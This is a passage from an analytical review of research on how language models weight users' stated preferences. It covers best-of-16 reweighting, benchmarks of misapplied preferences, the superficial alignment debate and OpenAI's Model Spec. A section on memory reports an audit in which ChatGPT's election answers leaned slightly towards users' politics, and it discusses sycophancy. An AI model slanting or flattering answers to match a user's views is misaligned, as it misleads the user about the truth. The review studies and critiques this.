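In a control with an irrelevant preference, which described the model as a creative fiction writer, accuracy on MATH500 was 74.8%, almost exactly the greedy score. A short instruction to solve the problem step by step gave 81.8%. The text must therefore suit the task, and taking 16 samples does not guarantee a gain. But the model also saw the fiction prompt when it wrote its answers, so there may have been worse answers to choose from. In a cleaner control, the model would write its answers with the real preference, and only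 the text used for scoring would change. The control would also use PrefEval, since the correct answer to a maths problem does not depend on the user's preferences.

### Were there good answers to choose from?

The published results don't show whether best-of-16 failed because none of the 16 answers was good or because the score picked the wrong one. If each answer had an independent 12% chance of satisfying a persona-driven preference, 87% of questions would have at least one good answer among the 16, but REAR scored 16.2. With explicit preferences after 100 unrelated turns, an independent 4% chance per answer would give 48% of questions at least one good answer, but REAR scored 5.6.

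The most likely reason for these gaps is that some questions are much harder than others. A model might satisfy the preference in nearly every answer to a few questions and in none of its answers to the rest. Changing the weight would not help best-of-16 on those harder questions, because it would have no good answer to choose. It is also possible that good answers were available and the REAR score missed many of them. Finding out would require reading all 16 answers to each question.

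The judge adds some uncertainty, because high strengths make replies more likely to mention the preference, and Zhang, Liu and August found that some AI judges overrate such replies. PrefEval's scoring rules limit this problem by failing any reply that mentions the preference and then violates it. Because PrefEval's users are invented, Zhang and colleagues report no ratings from the users themselves.

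The choice of models also limits the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues picked these models partly because their moderate scores left room for improvement. Larger and more recent models may weight preferences differently, and they have little room to improve on tasks they already do well.

### Rival explanations

A model might write a gamified study plan for a student who dislikes games because it gives that preference too little weight, but four other faults could lead to the same plan. Each of the five would produce a different pattern of results.

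| Explanation | What happens in the student's case | Effect of raising λ | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | The remark favours the study group, but too weakly | Better answers, up to a point | A higher λ |
| Missing information | The student has never mentioned games | None, since there is nothing to amplify | Asking the student |
| Failed retrieval | The remark is far back in the conversation and has almost no influence | Little | Putting the remark next to the question |
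| Failed inference | The model doesn't connect two rejected quiz apps with a dislike of games | Little, or harm if the inference is wrong | Stating the preference plainly |
| Missing ability | The model cannot write a good plan without games | None | Training, examples or a better model |

In PrefEval, the conversation always contains the user's preference, so missing information cannot explain the failures. But missing information may be common in ordinary use, where people seldom list their tastes before asking a question.

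Failed retrieval fits the results from long conversations better than those from short ones. In long conversations, REAR added fewer points the further back the preference was, as one would expect if the log-ratio were fading. For short conversations, Zhao and colleagues tested six models on explicit preferences after about 3,000 tokens, with both multiple-choice questions and free answers. Without a reminder, the models picked the suitable one of four options in 42–74% of cases, but their free answers seldom followed the preference. In many cases, they must have been able to find the preference when writing the free answers too.

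That gap fits the wrong-weight explanation, but it could also arise because four options that differ only in whether they suit the preference may prompt a model to look for a preference, much as a reminder does. Zhao and colleagues treat recognizing when to find and use a preference as a separate ability, which they call proactiveness. If a model doesn't use the remark until something prompts it to, realignment has nothing to amplify.

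The persona-driven results are consistent with Qwen failing to infer preferences, rather than underweighting them. With no unrelated turns added, it scored 67.0 on explicit preferences and 12.0 on persona-driven ones. The questions were the same, so Qwen could evidently write suitable answers to many of them. REAR closed only 7 points of the 55-point gap. If Qwen had inferred the preferences but underweighted them, REAR should have closed much more of it.

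Models satisfy two-thirds of preferences stated just before the question, which shows that they have most of the skill they need. Missing ability is therefore not the main problem here, although it is hard to rule out for any single question.

A more direct measurement would distinguish between several of these explanations. For each failure, a researcher could write one answer that respects the preference and one that violates it, then compare their log-ratios. If the model underweights the preference, the suitable answer should have a clearly higher log-ratio because of the remark, but still not be the more probable of the two. If retrieval or inference has failed, the two log-ratios should be about equal.

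On present evidence, underweighting probably causes a fair share of failures when the user plainly stated the preference a few turns earlier, but a much smaller share when the user only hinted at it or stated it long ago.

### Does post-training mostly select existing abilities?

The realignment view is part of a wider dispute about whether post-training adds abilities or brings out those a model already has. If it mostly brings them out, it is more plausible that a model could serve a new user without learning anything.

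The dispute took its current form in 2023, when *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which style and format to use with people. *LIMA* tested this by fine-tuning a pretrained model on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) then compared pretrained models with their aligned versions and found that both ranked the same token first at most positions. A fixed prompt, with no training, removed much of the difference between their answers.

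Critics replied that models gain more than style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that training a model on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either maths or multi-step questions, improved it far more on that task than training it on 1,000 LIMA-style examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how much of alignment a model can acquire from simple changes to its final layer, which turns its internal state into token scores. These changes were enough to make answers safe and free of abuse, but not to match the aligned model on maths or truthfulness.

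That division may carry over to personal preferences. Changing tone resembles the tasks the final layer could handle, and Amulet's best results were on tone. Working out whether a product contains an ingredient the user avoids is more like the maths.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to settle what the hypothesis means. They measure how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score on a task. They define this as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with access to the model. The program might contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small adapter. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

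Some programs were very short. The three pretrained models tested scored 2.6–29.6% on school maths problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. But the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes added little. On this account, post-training makes abilities from pretraining much easier to reach. However, the post-training data included the training questions for both tasks in this comparison, which may explain part of the effect.

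Realignment would be an extreme case of such a short program. The sentence "I don't like games" takes 144 bits as plain text, and choosing one of five strengths takes fewer than three more. In these experiments, the shortest programs were prompts, which brought only modest gains. Higher scores usually required training examples or an adapter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test personal preferences, so a sentence and a number might be enough for some of these. A program's length also doesn't measure how much computation it uses, so a short program could start a long process in which the model learns something new.

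A similar argument concerns reinforcement learning. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes evidence that this training mainly makes existing solutions more likely, and evidence that it can produce behaviour the starting model lacked, such as checking work and backtracking. The survey leaves the question open. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* proves that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from whether final answers are right may need exponentially many attempts to improve significantly on its starting model.

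In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the answer depends on the starting model. Qu proposes measuring whether the model produces a correct solution within a practical number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each part separately. If it sometimes produces whole solutions, training can make it produce them more often. If it can do only the parts, it has to learn to combine them, and if it cannot do the parts either, it has to learn those too. Qu's experiments used artificial tasks and three small models.

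The same measurements would work for user preferences. If one of 16 study plans meets the student's wishes, realignment can select it. If the model can write study plans and can leave games out of a list of hobbies, but never writes a study plan without games, it needs practice in combining the two. Which case applies may differ from one preference to the next, so the general dispute can't settle it.

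### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining

Even if post-training changes a model's behaviour, the earlier behaviour may be easy to bring back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that a little further training disturbs what a model learned from the small alignment dataset much more than what it learned from the large pretraining dataset, just as pulling on a soft and a stiff spring joined end to end stretches the soft one more. Their proof relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, which they list as a limitation.

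In one experiment, they fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three stages. They then trained later versions on the outputs of earlier ones, and vice versa. The later versions reached a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two groups trained on different text, so the gap could partly arise because the earlier versions' outputs are easier to predict.

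In another experiment, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models with more positive training lost their good behaviour faster at first, then the decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining.

These findings help explain why a model's defaults persist, and they fit the view that alignment changes the strength of behaviours more than it replaces them. They are much weaker evidence about how models weigh a user's stated preference. Ji and colleagues changed the models by training them on examples, whereas the student's remark changes only the prompt. A model could return easily to its pretrained behaviour and still give that remark the right weight.

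### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would keep the candidate answers fixed and change only the preference's weight, λ. Researchers could recruit people to write down their own preferences and questions, including some questions where the preference is irrelevant. Current open-weight models of several sizes would each write 16 answers to every question, with the preference in the prompt and without a separate reasoning stage. The researchers would score the same 16 answers at λ = 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and record the top-scoring answer at each weight.

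The users would rate all 16 answers without knowing which strength had selected which. Their favourite would be the oracle, the best choice any selection method could have made. The high rating of a favourite out of 16 will be partly due to chance, so the users should rate it again on another day, mixed in with other answers. A random pick from the 16 would provide a lower baseline.

Researchers could then calculate how much of the possible improvement comes from changing the weight:

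(rating at the best λ − rating at λ = 1) / (rating of the oracle's choice − rating at λ = 1).

Suppose the average rating out of 10 is 5.2 at λ = 1, 6.2 at λ = 5 and 7.2 for the oracle. Reweighting would then recover half of the improvement that better selection could achieve. The researchers should choose the best λ with one group of users and measure its benefit with another, so that a lucky choice doesn't inflate the result.

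If ratings peaked at λ = 1, the diagnosis would be wrong for these models and preferences. If the oracle's choice were hardly better than a random one, choosing among the answers could not help, either because they were too alike or because the model could not write better ones. Generating new answers with a higher weight at every token would show whether reweighting can produce suitable answers that were not among the 16 samples.

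The researchers could test for failed retrieval by moving the preference next to the question, and then for failed inference by spelling out what the preference implies, for example that the student wants no quiz apps, points or leaderboards. They should also rescore the original answers using another user's preference. If that helped as much as the right preference did, the benefit would not be specific to the individual.

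The experiment would not need to be very large. If users preferred the answer chosen at a higher strength to the one chosen at λ = 1 in 60% of comparisons, about 200 independent comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish this from an even split. The study would need somewhat more because comparisons by the same person are not fully independent. Questions where both strengths select the same answer would not count.

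## When does more weight on preferences make answers worse?

More weight on a preference makes an answer worse when it reduces general quality by more than it improves the fit with the preference. Zhang and colleagues measured both effects for REAR, which selects answers using an adjustable weight λ on the stated preference. On PrefEval's explicit preferences, as λ rose, the helpfulness score fell, while the average score rose on two other checks, which tested whether the answer acknowledged the preference and avoided violating it. This helps explain why the overall score for best-of-16 peaked at λ = 20 and then declined.

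Some such trade-off is unavoidable when REAR chooses from a fixed set of answers. Write A for an answer's log-probability without the preference and L for its log-ratio, so that its score is A + λL. Suppose that answer 1 wins at λ₁ and answer 2 wins at a higher strength, λ₂. Then

A₁ + λ₁L₁ ≥ A₂ + λ₁L₂ and A₂ + λ₂L₂ ≥ A₁ + λ₂L₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(L₂ − L₁) ≥ 0, so L₂ is at least as large as L₁. The first inequality then implies that A₂ is no larger than A₁. So raising λ can only move the choice towards answers that the preference makes more likely and that are less likely given the question alone. In the earlier example with three replies, raising λ first favoured the study group and eventually the reply that mostly repeated the student's dislike.

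### Personalised answers that fit worse than generic ones

Trying to personalise an answer can also make it fit the user worse. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on ten sets of questions in subjects such as maths, medicine and social reasoning. Each simulated user had hidden, weighted preferences about how to explain the answer, such as how much jargon or reassurance to include. The models answered once with no information about the user, once after a chance to ask the user questions for up to five turns, and once with the full list of preferences.

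In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and question set (29%), answers written after the model asked the user questions fitted the user worse on average than generic answers. Each combination's result is an average over 1,000 scenarios, so the share of individual attempts that backfired could differ from 29%. In 16 of the 61 combinations, the loss was less than 5% of the gap between the generic answer and the one written with full information.

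Li and colleagues attribute the worse answers to over-correction and too few questions. Suppose a student weights plain language at 0.5, worked examples at 0.3 and encouragement at 0.2. A generic answer scores 4, 4 and 3 out of 5, for a weighted total of 3.8. The model asks one question, learns that the student likes encouragement, and writes a warmer answer that leaves out most of the examples. This answer scores 4, 2 and 5, for a total of 3.6. The model met the preference it discovered but neglected a more important one that the generic answer had already met.

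The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to fit the user better (a correlation of 0.445). But when models had to ask a fixed number of questions, a higher number led to a worse fit in maths and materials science. Asking too few questions is therefore only part of the explanation.

Personalisation also reduced the share of correct answers, from 65.2% with no information about the user to 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% after asking questions. The conversation was not the only cause, since accuracy also fell when models were given the full list. Accuracy fell by 12.1% on the AIME maths competition but rose by 5.4% on a test of common sense. Li and colleagues suspect that training on maths problems leaves models with few reliable solution methods, so they make mistakes when a preference, such as avoiding calculus, requires a different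 one. They did not test this explanation.

### Withholding a preference that does not belong

In the *PrefDisco* scenarios, the preferences always applied to the question. Remembered preferences often do not apply, and *PersonaMem-v3* showed that models also bring up personal details where users would not want them. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with formal letters and messages. A user may enjoy jokes and emojis in chat, but they would be inappropriate in a letter asking a court clerk for more time.

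The researchers combined ten invented users with 39 pairings of a recipient and a task, such as explaining a rental history to a tenant screening company. Each user's memory held about 152 items, including five preferences about role, style, tone, markers such as emojis, and nickname. Three of the researchers separately judged whether each preference suited each message, and the team kept only the cases on which all three agreed. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences suited a message.

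Ten models wrote the messages, and an AI judge checked which preferences appeared in them. The models misapplied 38–86% of the preferences they should have withheld. All ten could list the user's preferences when asked, so poor memory does not explain the errors. The table gives results for four of the models, with and without an instruction to use only preferences appropriate to the task.

| Model | Suitable preferences used | With instruction | Unsuitable preferences used | With instruction |
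|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 84.9% | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 84.8% | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 84.8% | 53.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 86.6% | 41.0% | 21.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro could evidently identify most of the unsuitable preferences, but it did so only when instructed. Its messages also scored 3.7 out of 5 for completing the task when its memory contained preferences, compared with 4.9 when it didn't. GPT-5.2's score barely changed.

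*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on preferences about the content of an answer. It used 1,227 pairs of situations. The preference and the request are the same in both situations, but the preference suits only one of them. In one pair, a user who likes mouth-numbingly hot food asks what to order at a noodle place. The user is eating alone in the first situation and sharing a bowl with someone who got hiccups from the table sauce in the second.

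Each model first chose among four replies, the same four in both situations, and then wrote its own answers without seeing any replies. A pair of written answers counted as a success only if the model used the preference where it belonged, left it out where it did not, and gave a suitable answer both times.

| Model | Chose the preference where it fits | Chose it where it does not | Used it in both written answers | Both written answers right |
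|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6% | 20.3% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

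Most models could recognise a suitable reply but seldom wrote one. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. When given replies to choose from, Claude Opus 5 chose the one that recommended ordinary drip coffee, but in its own answer it advised the user to skip the urn and walk to another shop.

Some coffee lovers would probably prefer that advice, so the scores for written answers depend heavily on the judge. Lu and colleagues used a single AI model as judge and did not check its verdicts against human ratings. They also excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as "X if alone, Y with company", though a user might find these helpful. But the memory clearly affected the answers. When the researchers removed it, the average score for using the preference where it did not belong fell from 65–84 to 8–16 out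 of 100 in the six models they report.

### Are models that follow preferences better also worse at withholding them?

Yoon and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that models that follow preferences more also misuse them more. Across their ten models, the correlation between using suitable preferences and using unsuitable ones is about 0.49. Without Mistral 7B, a small model that used few preferences of either kind, it drops to 0.07. Five models used 87–89% of the suitable preferences, yet their misuse ranged from 41% to 86%.

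In PairPref, the two rates were almost unrelated when models chose among replies (a correlation of 0.09), but closely related when models wrote their own answers (0.96 across the six models with published figures). Six models are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that when models write their own answers, they differ more in how strongly they apply a preference than in how well they judge whether it applies.

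In *BenchPreS*, turning on reasoning in two model families also increased the use of both suitable and unsuitable preferences. But when Yoon and colleagues told the models to be selective, Qwen3 235B used more of the suitable preferences and fewer of the unsuitable ones with reasoning than without it. A model can therefore get better at following suitable preferences without getting worse at withholding unsuitable ones, though giving all preferences more weight tends to increase the use of both kinds.

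### Does memory make answers more partisan?

Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth, is a more serious risk than an unwanted emoji. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states just before the midterm elections. Each participant asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated each answer's partisan slant on a seven-point scale, without being told whether memory was on.

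With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The shift is small, since the researchers equate 0.12 standard deviations with roughly a tenth of a point on the scale. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended how to vote in only two of 576 answers. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, with no substantial difference in sources or tone.

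In these preliminary results, answers leaned slightly towards users' politics, but this does not show that memory made them less accurate. The judges rated slant, and an answer can favour one side through its choice of facts even if all of them are true. The accuracy losses in *PrefDisco* are more direct evidence of errors, but those users had preferences about explanations, not opinions they wanted the model to confirm.

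### Why one fixed strength cannot serve every request

In the earlier example, the study-group plan overtakes the gamified one when λ exceeds 1.2. Suppose the same student asks for ideas for a younger brother's birthday party, and the brother loves games. Without the student's remark about disliking games, the model gives a party with games a log-probability of −20 and a craft afternoon −24. The remark raises the craft afternoon by 4 relative to the games, so the craft afternoon wins whenever λ is above 1. Any fixed λ high enough to correct the study plan therefore also favors the craft afternoon, which is the worse choice for the brother.

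More generally, a preference changes the answer once λ exceeds the top answer's original lead divided by the shift the preference causes. One λ can work for every request only if this threshold is lower for every request where the preference belongs than for any where it doesn't. This would not be a problem if the remark about games had no effect on the party request, but the written answers in *PairPref* suggest that preferences often influence answers where they should not.

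Different preferences can also need different weights in the same message. A tax official might welcome a user's preference for bold headings but not their taste for jokes, and REAR's single λ would strengthen both. A developer could instead compute a separate log-ratio for each preference and give each its own λ. With five preferences, this would require scoring every answer six times, once with no preferences and once with each. It would also assume that the preferences' effects add up, which may not be true when preferences interact.

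### Setting the weight by context

The simplest way to vary the weight is to tell the model to be selective. This worked well for some models in *BenchPreS* but less reliably in *PairPref*. There, with a stricter instruction, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both written answers in 54.0% of pairs, down from 71.0%, and its success rate rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. The same instruction made Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro use the preference in both answers slightly more often. When models chose among replies, the instruction reduced misuse in all eight models, but seven of them also used the preference less where it belonged.

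A developer could instead decide whether a preference applies before the model writes anything. Lu and colleagues tested a classifier that receives the preference, the request and the situation. It approved the preference in 87.9% of situations where the preference applied and 25.2% of those where it didn't, so it must have been right about both situations in 63–75% of pairs. That is far better than the 4–18% for written answers, but the models had to write a good answer as well as make the decision.

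Such a classifier could set λ to 0 whenever it rejects a preference. Unlike a written instruction, this would guarantee that the preference text cannot influence the answer. But the classifier needs information about the situation. A different classifier, given only the preference and the request, approved the preference 99.4% of the time, since a taste for spicy food, for example, always seems relevant to ordering dinner. Nobody has yet shown that combining this kind of classifier with REAR improves answers.

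The model can also ask the user. One short question, such as whether the party is for the student or the brother, would settle the example above. But questions take the user's time, and the models in *PrefDisco* often asked too few or made poor use of the replies. Each extra question was associated with about four times as much improvement in Google's models as in Anthropic's. Yoon and colleagues add that asking is impractical for agents that work without supervision. A sensible rule would be to ask when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, and otherwise to state the assumption so the user can correct it.

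### When should a user's preference give way?

The first argument for following people's preferences is autonomy. People usually know their own lives better than a developer does, and a model that quietly overrides their preferences replaces their judgement with someone else's. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* argues that the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if models chose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society.

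Users also gain from personalisation in ways that general measures of quality miss. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) estimated users' preferences and compared ways of choosing among several models' answers. Choosing by both the prompt and the user's preferences had a predicted win rate of 65% against always using the model with the highest average utility, compared with 54% for choosing by the prompt alone. The personalised choices came from models with lower average benchmark scores, so a lower score on a general test does not prove that personalisation has harmed the user.

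The case for limiting the weight on a user's preferences is that they don't determine what is true or what other people are owed. If a student who dislikes games asks whether games help people learn maths, the answer should report the evidence, whatever the student hopes to hear. A user's preference for frankness doesn't justify revealing a friend's illness. The case for safety limits is similar, because a dangerous answer may harm people other than the user.

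Many apparent conflicts disappear once we consider what the user wants from the particular request. Someone ordering for a friend normally wants the friend to enjoy the meal, so setting aside their own taste respects their wishes. About 41% of the *PairPref* pairs depend on who else is present or whom the request is for. The remaining conflicts are harder to resolve, including those where a user wants only agreement or wants help that would hurt someone else.

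OpenAI sets out its position on such cases in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can direct a model only within the limits set by OpenAI and the application's developer. When comparing job offers, a model may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows the user these assumptions and lets the user correct them.

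Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several examples of preferences giving way:

| Situation | What ChatGPT should do |
|---|---|
| A user who asked for help resisting impulse purchases of sweets orders a chocolate cake | Ask once, then place the order if the user confirms |
| The same user orders cupcakes for their child's class | Place the order without asking |
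| A pregnant user wants to email colleagues about changing restaurants | Mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy |
| A committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court ruling | Give both sides' arguments unless the user has asked for a partisan view |

The last example reflects a general rule. Users may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer from their politics that they want one. One reason is that a person who asks for one side's case knows the answer is one-sided, while a person whose chatbot has inferred their politics may not. The distinction is weaker for standing instructions, since someone who asked for a partisan view months ago may have forgotten.

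The election audit began two days after OpenAI published this rule, and it found the kind of slant the rule is meant to prevent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. The cupcake example fits this criticism, because almost nobody thinks a child's classmates should go without cake. A harder case would be a user who, on medical advice, asked for help avoiding sweets and now confirms an order for them every evening.
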